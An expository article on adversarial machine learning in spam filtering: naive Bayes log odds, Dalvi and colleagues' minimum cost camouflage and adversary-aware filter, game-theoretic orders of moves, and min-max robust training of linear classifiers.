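# From predicting the spammer's best response to min-max adversarial training

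## Classifiers, attackers and the order of moves

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learned systems that people have a reason to fool. In spam filtering, for example, spammers rewrite blocked messages until some get through. The two main lines of defence both add some game theory to ordinary classification. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a spam filter that computed how a spammer would best disguise a message and classified mail accordingly. Since 2017 the standard defence for neural networks has been to train them on each input altered in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows. Developers now use related methods to train language models to refuse harmful requests.

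A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, an algorithm learns how to label new documents from a training set that people have labeled by hand (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*). Ling-Spam, one early public collection for spam, holds 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*) assembled it to test filters on the same messages.

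Spam is by convention the positive class, so a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. False positives are usually much worse. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, estimated that they are about ten times worse for most users. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, adds that the actual harm from each error varies from user to user, and that a false positive does far more damage when the server deletes blocked mail than when it moves the mail to a folder.

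### Adding up the evidence in a message

Naive Bayes, which Dalvi and colleagues called the de facto standard classifier for spam, starts from odds: the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. The logarithm of that ratio, the log odds, is zero when the two are equally likely, positive when spam is likelier and negative when legitimate mail is. For a message $x$ with words $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

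$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term compares how often one word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, using counts from the training set. The filter adds the terms and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

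The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. It works well even though this assumption is false. In Graham's mail, for example, the word "offers" had a spam probability of .96, but Graham reckoned that "special offers" would score .99 and "approach offers" .1 or less.

A message that Graham's filter only just blocked shows the arithmetic. Graham gave each word a spam probability $p$, which converts to log odds as $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and treated spam and legitimate mail as equally likely beforehand, so the first term drops out. Five of the words were:

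| Word | Spam probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | .990 | +4.60 |
| enter | .908 | +2.28 |
| valuable | .823 | +1.54 |
| very | .148 | −1.75 |
| shortest | .047 | −3.00 |

The filter used the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from .5. Their log odds sum to about 2.23, or a probability of .9027. Graham blocked anything above .9, or 2.20 in log odds, so the spam was over the threshold by only 0.03. Adding the word "Perl" would have got it through. In Graham's mail, "Perl" had a spam probability of .01, or log odds of −4.60, so it would have displaced "valuable" from the fifteen and lowered the total to about −3.9.

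The threshold depends on how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let a spam message through. If it is λ times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed λ. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried λ = 1, 9 and 999, which put the threshold at 0, 2.20 and 6.91 in log odds; Graham's cut-off of .9 corresponds to λ = 9. The most elaborate version of their filter caught 82.8% of the spam in Ling-Spam at λ = 1 and 63.1% at λ = 999. They still judged it unfit for deleting mail, because at λ = 999 a single blocked legitimate message could make the filter worse than no filter.

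### Loss, gradients and refusal

Naive Bayes sets its parameters by counting, while most modern classifiers adjust theirs repeatedly to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A spam message that the model rates 90% likely to be spam has a loss of 0.11, and one that it rates 10% likely has a loss of 2.30. Training uses a smooth quantity like this, called a surrogate loss, instead of the number of errors, because that number stays constant as a parameter changes and then jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter.

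The gradient contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* describe gradient descent as subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, and repeating until the updates become tiny.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters. Logistic regression is a simpler, less flexible model that adds up weighted words much as naive Bayes does. According to lecture slides from Wellesley College, its loss has a single minimum that gradient descent is sure to find, but the loss of a neural network comes with no such guarantee. Training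 a network takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but an attacker can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to an image or a message raises the loss fastest, which helps the attacker fool the network.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by picking one piece after another. A refusal is generated text that declines a request, so the model does not need a separate "block" label. It can still make the same two kinds of error as a spam filter. Helping with a harmful request corresponds to letting spam into the inbox, and refusing a harmless request, called over-refusal, corresponds to blocking a legitimate message.

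### When the mail changes because of the filter

Learning theory usually assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which lets an engineer measure accuracy on held-out messages and expect roughly the same accuracy next month. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) observe in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that spam filtering violates this assumption, because senders can take the filter into account when writing new messages. Suppose "madam" is common in spam and rare elsewhere, so the filter gives it a large positive weight. Spammers find that messages containing "madam" don't arrive and drop the word, so the weight no longer reflects how often the word appears in spam. A larger training set from before the filter's release would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what spam used to look like.

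Perdomo and colleagues gave this situation a general form in 2020, under the name performative prediction. The central device, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, is a distribution map: $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ stands for the data that arise once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The expected loss becomes

$$\text{Risk}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

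In the standard theory, $\theta$ appears only in the loss $\ell$. Here it also appears in the distribution, so changing the filter changes both how it classifies each message and which messages come in.

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003 a flood of messages advertised playing cards with the faces of "Iraq's Most Wanted", then quickly abated, and the campaign's vocabulary lost most of its value for identifying spam. The share of spam in the mail also varied, from about 67% to 99% across the weeks of 2002 by Fawcett's estimate. These changes are ordinary concept drift. By contrast, spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and invisible HTML comments in the middle of words make sense only as a response to software that looks for the intact word. Dalvi and colleagues made the same distinction, noting that learning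 methods built for drift let the source of the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

The two are hard to tell apart from the data alone. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call them intrinsic and performative drift, and note that existing drift detectors register a change but don't identify which kind it is. They propose an experiment in which they replace the model's predictions for some of the incoming data with labels in a checkerboard pattern, swap the labels at fixed intervals, and test whether inputs become more or less frequent in the regions that received a particular label. In simulations with no performative drift, the test gave a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. A mail service that tried this would have to deliver some spam and block some legitimate mail on purpose.

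One response to both kinds of change is to keep retraining the filter. Graham was hopeful about this because a misspelling that spammers invent to dodge the filter soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word. But he also thought that anyone with a plan for stopping spam should be able to say how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. Game theory provides terms for describing how spammers would respond to such a filter.

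### Who moves first

An email provider can run a light filter or a strict one, and a spammer can send plain spam or disguise it. Both filters stop plain spam. Disguised spam gets past both, but it needs a much heavier disguise to get past the strict one. The provider starts with 3 points, loses 2 if spam arrives, and loses 1 if it runs the strict filter, which blocks some legitimate mail. The spammer gains 3 points if the spam arrives, and loses 2 for disguising it against the light filter or 4 against the strict one. Each cell gives the provider's result first.

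| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Strict filter | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |

The provider's numbers come from an example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) that shows how much can depend on the order of moves.

A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff, given what the other player has done. The spammer's best response to the light filter is to disguise the spam, which yields 1 rather than 0. If the filter is strict, it is to send plain spam, or in effect to give up, which yields 0 rather than −1. The provider's best response is the light filter whatever the spammer does, since it yields 3 rather than 2 in one case and 1 rather than 0 in the other.

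If both players choose simultaneously, the provider will run the light filter, and the spammer, who can work that out, will disguise the spam. The provider then gets a payoff of 1. This pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Suppose instead that the provider commits first and the spammer sees the choice before replying, which makes this a Stackelberg game with the provider as leader and the spammer as follower. If the provider commits to the strict filter, disguise is not worthwhile, so the spammer sends plain spam and the provider gets 2. The commitment has to be binding, because once the spam is plain the provider would do better to switch back to the light filter. As Conitzer notes of the original example, a mere announcement would therefore not convince anyone.

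A provider would never find the strict filter by retraining alone. When it refits to the mail it receives, it sees disguised spam, finds that the light filter works best on it, and keeps that filter. The literature on performative prediction distinguishes the two outcomes. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own use brings about, as the light filter is here. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once the data had changed in response, as the strict filter is in the table.

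The right game for email depends on what spammers can see. Brückner and Scheffer make the filter the leader because a sender can probe it with trial messages. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study simultaneous moves instead, because providers do not publish full details of their defences and assuming a fully informed spammer is therefore usually pessimistic. But if the simultaneous game has several Nash equilibria and the two sides aim at different ones, both may do arbitrarily badly. A real filter also has far more than two settings. With only five yes-or-no word features, there are 32 possible messages and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues gave up on computing an equilibrium in general and fixed an order of moves.

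The order of moves matters much less in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players can choose at random, with probabilities they set in advance, a player can guarantee the same expected payoff going first as going second. Conitzer points out that in such games the best strategy to commit to is also the Nash strategy.

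The table is not zero-sum, and a provider that treats it as zero-sum does worse. Such a provider compares the lowest result in each row, 1 for the light filter and 0 for the strict one, and chooses the light filter. The spammer disguises, and the provider gets 1. If the provider had correctly predicted the spammer's reply, it would have chosen the strict filter and got 2. Brückner and colleagues make the same point about email in general, arguing that planning for the greatest possible damage is often too pessimistic because a fraudster's profit is not the exact opposite of the provider's goals. However, predicting the reply relies on assumptions about the spammer's motives. Someone who wanted to annoy people rather than sell to them might send disguised spam through the strict filter at a loss, leaving the provider with 0.

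The 2004 filter assumed that every change has a drawback for the spammer, who stops when the drawbacks outweigh the gains. Min-max training of neural networks does not model the attacker's motives and instead sets a fixed limit on the alteration. How does predicting a self-interested attacker's response relate to training against the worst permitted change?

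## Predicting the spammer's cheapest disguise

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues started with an ordinary naive Bayes filter. For each spam message it would block, they worked out the cheapest change that would get the message through, and whether a spammer would find that change worth making. They then corrected the filter's probabilities to allow for the predicted disguises. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, names this as the earliest work in the field, which many researchers think began ten years later.

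### What each side gains and pays

In the model, a spammer starts with a message $x$ and may replace it with an altered version $A(x)$. Legitimate senders change nothing. The filter receives the result and blocks it or passes it. Each side attaches a number, its utility, to every outcome. The experiments used these numbers, with the filter's utility first and the spammer's second:

| | Spam | Legitimate mail |
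|---|---|---|
| Filter passes it | −1, 20 | 1, 0 |
| Filter blocks it | 1, 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000; 0 |

Dalvi and colleagues repeated the experiments with each of the three penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

The model also gives both sides costs. Measuring feature $i$ of a message may cost the filter $V_i$. In counter-terrorism, measuring a feature can take many staff and intrude on people's privacy, but reading the words of an email costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments did not test this part of the model. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ costs the spammer $W_i(x_i, x_i')$, which is zero if the feature stays the same. The attack cost of a whole disguise, $W(x,x')$, is the sum over the features changed. This cost need not be money and can also reflect that the edited message no longer sells the product.

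Let $y$ be the true class of a message, $C$ the filter's decision and $M$ the set of features that the filter measures. The filter's expected utility is

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_{i\in M} V_i\Big]$$

and the spammer's is

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big]$$

These are not opposites, so the game is not zero-sum: if a spammer spends 5 on a disguise, the filter does not gain 5.

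The payoff of a successful disguise is the difference between having a spam message passed and having it blocked:

$$\Delta U_A = U_A(\text{pass},\text{spam}) - U_A(\text{block},\text{spam})$$

A spammer will disguise a message only if the filter would otherwise block it and the cheapest successful disguise costs less than $\Delta U_A$, which is 20 − 0 = 20 in the experiments.

### The minimum cost camouflage

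To find that disguise, the spammer needs to know how far a message is above the filter's threshold. The filter blocks a message when blocking has the higher expected utility, which happens when the odds of spam exceed

$$\frac{U_C(\text{pass},\text{legit}) - U_C(\text{block},\text{legit})}{U_C(\text{block},\text{spam}) - U_C(\text{pass},\text{spam})}$$

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, or 1.70 in log odds. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the log-odds threshold to 3.92 and 6.22. A message's gap, $\text{gap}(x)$, is the amount by which its log odds exceed the threshold.

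Naive Bayes adds up one term per feature, so each change lowers the total by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer changes. Call that amount $\Delta_i(x_i')$ when feature $i$ changes to $x_i'$. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes whose reductions add up to at least the gap. Let $\delta_{i,x_i'}$ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_i\sum_{x_i'} W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}$$

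$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\sum_{x_i'} \Delta_i(x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'} \ge \text{gap}(x), \qquad \sum_{x_i'}\delta_{i,x_i'}\le 1 \text{ for each } i$$

The last condition allows each feature at most one new value. This is an integer linear program: everything in it is a weighted sum, and the variables can take only whole-number values. Dalvi and colleagues call the altered message that solves it the minimum cost camouflage of $x$, or $\text{MCC}(x)$. The spammer's whole strategy is then

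$$A(x) = \begin{cases}\text{MCC}(x) & \text{if naive Bayes blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,\text{MCC}(x)) < \Delta U_A\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a message has log odds of 3.0 and the filter's threshold is 0. The spammer can add any of three words, which lower the log odds by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7 and cost 1 each. The best two lower the log odds by only 2.6, so the spammer needs all three. Adding them costs 3 and brings the log odds down to −0.3. With a payoff of 20, the spammer nets 17.

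When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the most effective words first until the message passes, but when costs differ, this method can miss the cheapest disguise. Suppose the log odds must fall by 3.0. A five-letter word costs 0.5 and lowers them by 2.0, while a nine-letter word costs 0.9 and lowers them by 3.0. The short word lowers the log odds more per letter, but a spammer who adds it first still needs the long one, for a total cost of 1.4. The long word alone is enough and costs 0.9. The same difficulty arises in the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a camouflage problem, so the camouflage problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly.

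Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the log odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by $w$ units with changes to the first $i$ features only. Then

$$F(i,w) = \min_{x_i'}\Big[W_i(x_i,x_i') + F\big(i-1,\; w-\Delta_i(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

where one of the options is to leave feature $i$ as it is. If $w$ is zero or less, the cost is 0, because the message already passes. If $w$ is positive and no features remain, the cost is infinite.

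Measured in tenths, the gap in the example is 30 and the three words are worth 16, 10 and 7. Without the third word, the first two can supply only 26, so that branch has infinite cost. With the third word, the first two must supply the remaining 23. The first word supplies only 16, so the spammer also needs the second, which leaves 13 for the first to cover. The total cost is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

The running time grows with the product of the gap, measured in rounding units, and the total number of values that the features can take. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Messages with a large enough gap need no search. If the most effective word lowers the log odds by 1.6 per unit of cost, a spammer with a payoff of 20 can lower them by at most 32, so a message with a gap above 32 is never worth disguising.

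### Correcting the filter

Once the filter's designers can compute $A(x)$ for any message, they know what spam will look like when it arrives. Of the probabilities in the naive Bayes formula, only $P(x'\mid\text{spam})$ has to change. The overall share of spam stays the same, and so does the distribution of legitimate mail. The corrected probability adds up every original message that a spammer would turn into $x'$:

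$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The sum includes $x'$ itself if a spammer who started with $x'$ would send it unchanged, either because the naive filter already passes it or because disguising it would cost too much. The adversary-aware classifier replaces the old probability with the corrected one and otherwise decides as before.

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that the original message in the example has $P(x\mid\text{spam}) = 0.004$. The disguised message has $P(x'\mid\text{spam}) = 0.00074$ and $P(x'\mid\text{legit}) = 0.001$. The naive filter gives $x'$ spam odds of 0.74, below the threshold of 1, and passes it. The aware filter adds $P(x\mid\text{spam})$ to $P(x'\mid\text{spam})$ and gets 0.004 + 0.00074 = 0.00474. This raises the odds to 4.74, so the filter blocks $x'$.

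The threshold of 1 means that the two kinds of error are equally bad. With the mildest penalty in the experiments, the threshold would be 5.5 and the spammer's gap would be only 1.30. The first word alone would close that gap, so the disguised message would be different.

The hard part is finding all the originals. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example with a vocabulary of 54 words and a spammer who can change any number of them. Each message that arrives then has 2⁵⁴ possible originals, or about 18 quadrillion.

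Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search with a theorem about partly completed disguises. If $x'$ is the cheapest disguise for $x$, it is also the cheapest disguise for any message produced by making only some of the changes from $x$ to $x'$. Otherwise, a spammer could change $x$ into the partly altered message and then into a cheaper disguise, at a lower total cost than changing $x$ into $x'$. The proof needs the triangle inequality, which here means that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), which concerns people who alter their data to obtain a favourable decision, also assumes that costs obey this inequality and that making no change costs nothing.

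The theorem lets the filter start by undoing one change at a time. If undoing a change does not give a message that a spammer would disguise as $x'$, the filter can skip every original that requires that change. The probabilities of the originals one change away add up to a lower bound on the total probability of all the altered originals. Dalvi and colleagues used this bound in their experiments and found that it worked well.

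In the example, the lower bound includes the three messages that lack just one of the added words, but not $x$, which is three changes away. Under the independence assumption of naive Bayes, those three alone put the odds at 4.6 or more. The three messages that lack two of the words would also become $x'$. With all seven originals, the odds are at least 15, so the figure of 4.74, which includes only one of them, is conservative.

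### Three attacks on Ling-Spam

The main tests used Ling-Spam, which contains 481 spam messages. Dalvi and colleagues divided it into ten parts for cross-validation, testing a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. They simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add words at a cost of 1 each, so a payoff of 20 allowed about 20 additions. The second could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, so the same payoff allowed about 200 characters. The third could not add anything but could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per replacement. This represented a spammer who wants to keep the message's meaning and can't call a product "free" without setting off the filter.

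The table gives the number of spam messages missed, with the number of legitimate messages blocked in brackets.

| Attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 (2) | 124 (1) | 165 (1) |
| Added words | Naive Bayes | 481 (2) | 481 (1) | 481 (1) |
| Added words | Aware | 93 (0) | 123 (0) | 164 (0) |
| Added words, priced by length | Naive Bayes | 477 (2) | 477 (1) | 477 (1) |
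| Added words, priced by length | Aware | 94 (0) | 124 (0) | 165 (0) |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 (2) | 413 (1) | 414 (1) |
| Synonyms | Aware | 164 (1) | 196 (0) | 229 (0) |

With a penalty of 10, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after spammers added words. Against the same attack, the aware filter missed 93, almost exactly the original number, probably because the correction does little about spam that naive Bayes already let through. Spammers have no reason to alter those messages, so the filter has no disguise to undo. Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack because most words have few synonyms, but the aware filter recovered less of the loss and missed 164.

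At a penalty of 10, the counts for added words give naive Bayes an average utility of 0.93 before the attack and 0.66 after it, compared with 0.94 for the aware filter, where the maximum is 1 per message. At a penalty of 1,000, the aware filter averages 0.89 under attack, while naive Bayes averaged 0.54 without one. Nearly all of that difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked and the aware filter passed, since a single message changes the average by 0.35 at that penalty.

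The attack is also easier on Ling-Spam than it would be on most people's mail. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which describes how the collection was made, reports that the legitimate messages are more topic-specific than most users' mail, and that the spam came from the first author's own inbox, not from the linguistics list. A few linguistic terms are therefore likely to be very strong evidence that a message is legitimate, and a spammer can easily add them.

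The attack did even more damage in a second collection, Email-Data, which has 789 spam messages and 642 messages about conferences and jobs. It pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero, while the aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. Filters trained on Ling-Spam and tested on Email-Data did only slightly worse than filters trained on Email-Data itself. The aware filter was also fast, taking under 5 milliseconds per message in every scenario. The slowest computation, finding disguises when changes were weighted by length, took about 500 milliseconds.

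### What the prediction takes for granted

The method assumes full information. The spammer knows the filter's probabilities, thresholds and utilities, and the filter's designers know the spammer's costs and payoff. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, but expected that each side could make a rough guess at the other's information. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) criticize the assumption more strongly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, because attackers in security try to conceal such information.

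Full information is what makes the correction so simple: each original either becomes $x'$ for certain or never does. A designer who is unsure of the spammer's costs can instead give each disguise a probability and weight the originals accordingly. Rios Insua and colleagues report a test of this on another spam collection, with spammers who added one word typical of legitimate mail. The attack reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the filter with weighted disguises reached 91.9%. (Attackers, too, often lack full knowledge of the filter.)

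The method also requires training data that no spammer has altered, because the sum over originals uses the frequencies of undisguised spam. A provider that has been filtering mail for years may have little such data, because its recent spam already contains disguises aimed at earlier filters and its old spam may advertise things nobody sells any more.

Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer believes the filter is plain naive Bayes, which makes no allowance for disguises. The predicted attack is therefore the best response to the old filter, even though the provider deploys a new one.

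In the worked example, naive Bayes blocks the original message $x$ and a disguise costs only 3, so under the model no spammer would send $x$ unchanged. Its corrected probability, $P_A(x\mid\text{spam})$, is therefore zero, and the aware filter passes it. A spammer who knew about the new filter would send $x$ undisguised, at no cost, and gain the full 20.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment with added words. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack. Adding words then got all 387 through, so each had a disguise that cost less than the payoff. By the formula, the aware filter would have passed all of these messages if spammers had sent them unaltered. The results don't show this because Dalvi and colleagues tested the aware filter only against the attack they had designed it for.

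They did notice that the same effect has a benefit. Spammers rarely send a message unaltered in this model, so the filter lets through legitimate mail that happens to resemble plain spam, and false positives nearly disappear. The weighted filter of Rios Insua and colleagues also did better under attack than naive Bayes did on clean mail. They mention a more general explanation, that allowing for an adversary regularizes a model, which means it keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. For the 2004 filter, the rarity of unaltered spam seems to be a sufficient explanation. A provider could guard against plain spam by running the old filter alongside the new one and blocking whatever either rejects, but the false positives would return.

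Several later authors objected to the limited number of moves. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the method as the first two steps of a longer sequence of best responses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) notes that "each player can adapt only once" and computes Nash equilibria instead. In a Stackelberg game with the filter as leader, the provider would judge each candidate filter by the spammer's best response to it.

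Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium always exists in a restricted version of the game, where each change either has a cost of 1 or is impossible, and that it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But computing it requires the exact probability of every message, which neither side has. An equilibrium also requires the opponent to play optimally, which they thought unrealistic. They instead analyzed a sequence of moves closer to what they saw in practice, where a provider deploys an ordinary filter, spammers learn to beat it and the provider responds.

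### When both sides keep adapting

In practice the spammers would then respond again. If they went back to sending plain spam, as the worked example suggests they should, the provider's best response would be to return to the original naive Bayes filter.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a repeated game on Ling-Spam in which the spammer disguised messages by adding words. The camouflage algorithm needs a filter that sums separate terms, which the aware filter doesn't do, so they had the spammer approximate that filter. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and worked out the cheapest disguises against that model. The provider then built its next aware filter from the same model. The approximation seemed fair, because the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the filter it imitated. But from the second round on, the assumption of untouched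 training data no longer held, because the provider estimated its probabilities from already disguised mail while the spammer kept starting from the original messages.

The aware filter did much better than naive Bayes in every round, and its advantage was largest with a penalty of 1,000. But the game never converged, and the filter's utility alternated between two values.

The words the spammers added caused this. Suppose "phonology" is strong evidence of legitimate mail in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages, so it becomes common in spam, and the next model no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammers then drop it and switch to other words, such as "syntax". Now "phonology" appears only in real messages about linguistics, so the next model again treats it as strong evidence of legitimate mail, while "syntax" loses its value. The spammers switch back, and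 the cycle repeats.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, call this adaptation a never-ending game. They suggest that a provider should estimate the game's equilibrium before investing in a filter, because a feature that works well at first may be of little use after spammers adapt to it. Dalvi and colleagues listed the repeated game first among their open problems. They wanted to know how far one could derive the sequence of responses mathematically, and under what conditions it would converge.

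## Guarding linear classifiers against the worst permitted change

Dalvi and colleagues needed to know the spammer's costs and payoff to predict a disguise, and a spammer who did something unexpected could get past their filter. A designer can instead define the permitted set, every altered version of a message that an attacker can produce, and choose the classifier that does best against the most damaging one. The designer then doesn't need to know the attacker's motives. By 2006 researchers were training spam filters this way, using mathematics from engineering and statistics.

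### Solutions that hold for every value in a set

Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the decision whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Robust optimization applies the same rule to problems whose numbers are uncertain. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) describes a problem with 1,000 variables, taken from a standard test library, in which errors of 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint can make the supposedly optimal solution miss the required value by 450%. Their remedy is to specify the set of values that the coefficients might take and accept only solutions that satisfy the constraints for every value in the set. This guarantees nothing about values outside the set. For each problem in the library, protection against 0.1% errors made the result less than 1% worse.

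*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that only the mean and covariance of each class are known. It minimizes the highest probability of error that any distribution with those properties could produce. *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002) instead places the uncertainty around each training point. It surrounds every point with a sphere of the same radius and finds the boundary that still separates the two classes when the spheres are as large as possible. This is the boundary found by the support vector machine (SVM), which was already a popular classifier. A 2003 report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis continued this work on imprecisely known data points. These studies treated the uncertainty as noise, not as changes someone chose in order to cause errors.

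### Deleting the K most useful words

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) replaced noise with an opponent who can delete up to K features from each message by setting their values to zero, as if the words were absent. They also had accidental losses in mind, such as dead pixels in a camera or a word like "hurricane" that marks spam for a while and then disappears.

Their linear classifier gives each feature a weight $w_j$ and decides by the sign of $w\cdot x = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Let $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin, $y\,w\cdot x$, is positive when the classifier is right, and a larger margin means a clearer decision. The hinge loss is $[1 - y\,w\cdot x]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A margin of 1 or more therefore has no loss, and each unit below 1 adds one unit of loss. An SVM minimizes this surrogate loss plus a penalty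 on large weights.

Globerson and Roweis replaced the ordinary hinge loss with its worst case:

$$h_{wc}(w;x,y) = \max_{\alpha\in\{0,1\}^d,\ \sum_j\alpha_j=K}\big[1 - y\,w\cdot(x\circ(1-\alpha))\big]_+$$

Here $\alpha_j=1$ means that the opponent deletes feature $j$, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The formula requires exactly K deletions, but deleting a word that the message does not contain changes nothing, so the opponent can in effect delete fewer. Training then solves

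$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i h_{wc}(w;x_i,y_i)$$

where $C$ sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty on the weights. This is a min-max objective. The inner maximization finds the most damaging deletion for the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion ways to choose which features to delete from a message, but the opponent doesn't need to try them all. The margin is a sum of contributions $y\,w_jx_j$, and deleting a feature removes its contribution without affecting the others. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions. In the 2004 model, changes to different words could carry different penalties, which made finding the disguise with the smallest total penalty NP-hard. Here every deletion uses one unit of the budget, so sorting the contributions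 is enough.

Suppose three words contribute 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the margin, for a total of 2.0 and a hinge loss of 0. With K = 1, the opponent deletes the first word, so the margin falls to 0.8 and the loss rises to 0.2. If the words had instead contributed 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the total would still be 2.0, but the deletion would reduce the margin only to 1.3 and the loss would stay at 0. Training on the worst case therefore favours weights spread over many words.

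The permitted set also includes unaltered spam, so this filter does not have the 2004 filter's weakness against spammers who go back to sending it. However, the opponent also deletes words from legitimate mail. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe the game as zero-sum in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). Treating it as zero-sum is overcautious for email, since spammers have no interest in getting other people's legitimate messages blocked.

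### From two problems to one

The objective still has a maximum inside a minimum, which standard software cannot handle directly. Write $c_j = y\,w_jx_j$ for the contributions and $s$ for the sum of the K largest, so that the worst-case loss is $[1 - y\,w\cdot x + s]_+$. Now choose any cut-off $z$. Each of the K largest contributions is at most $z$ plus the amount by which it exceeds $z$, so $s$ can't be more than $Kz + \sum_j [c_j - z]_+$. The two are equal when $z$ is the K-th largest contribution. Therefore

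$$s = \min_z\Big(Kz + \sum_j [c_j - z]_+\Big)$$

For contributions of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with K = 1, a cut-off of 1.2 gives 1.2, which is the right answer. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.4, and every cut-off gives at least 1.2.

Replacing a maximum with an equal minimum in this way is called duality. It lets the computer minimize over the weights and the cut-offs together, in a single convex quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. But this program needs a variable for every feature of every training message, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible only up to roughly a thousand messages and a thousand features.

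They also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every message. This opponent is weaker, but its best choice is harder to compute because sorting each message's contributions separately no longer gives the answer. They knew of no efficient method when K was around 10 or more.

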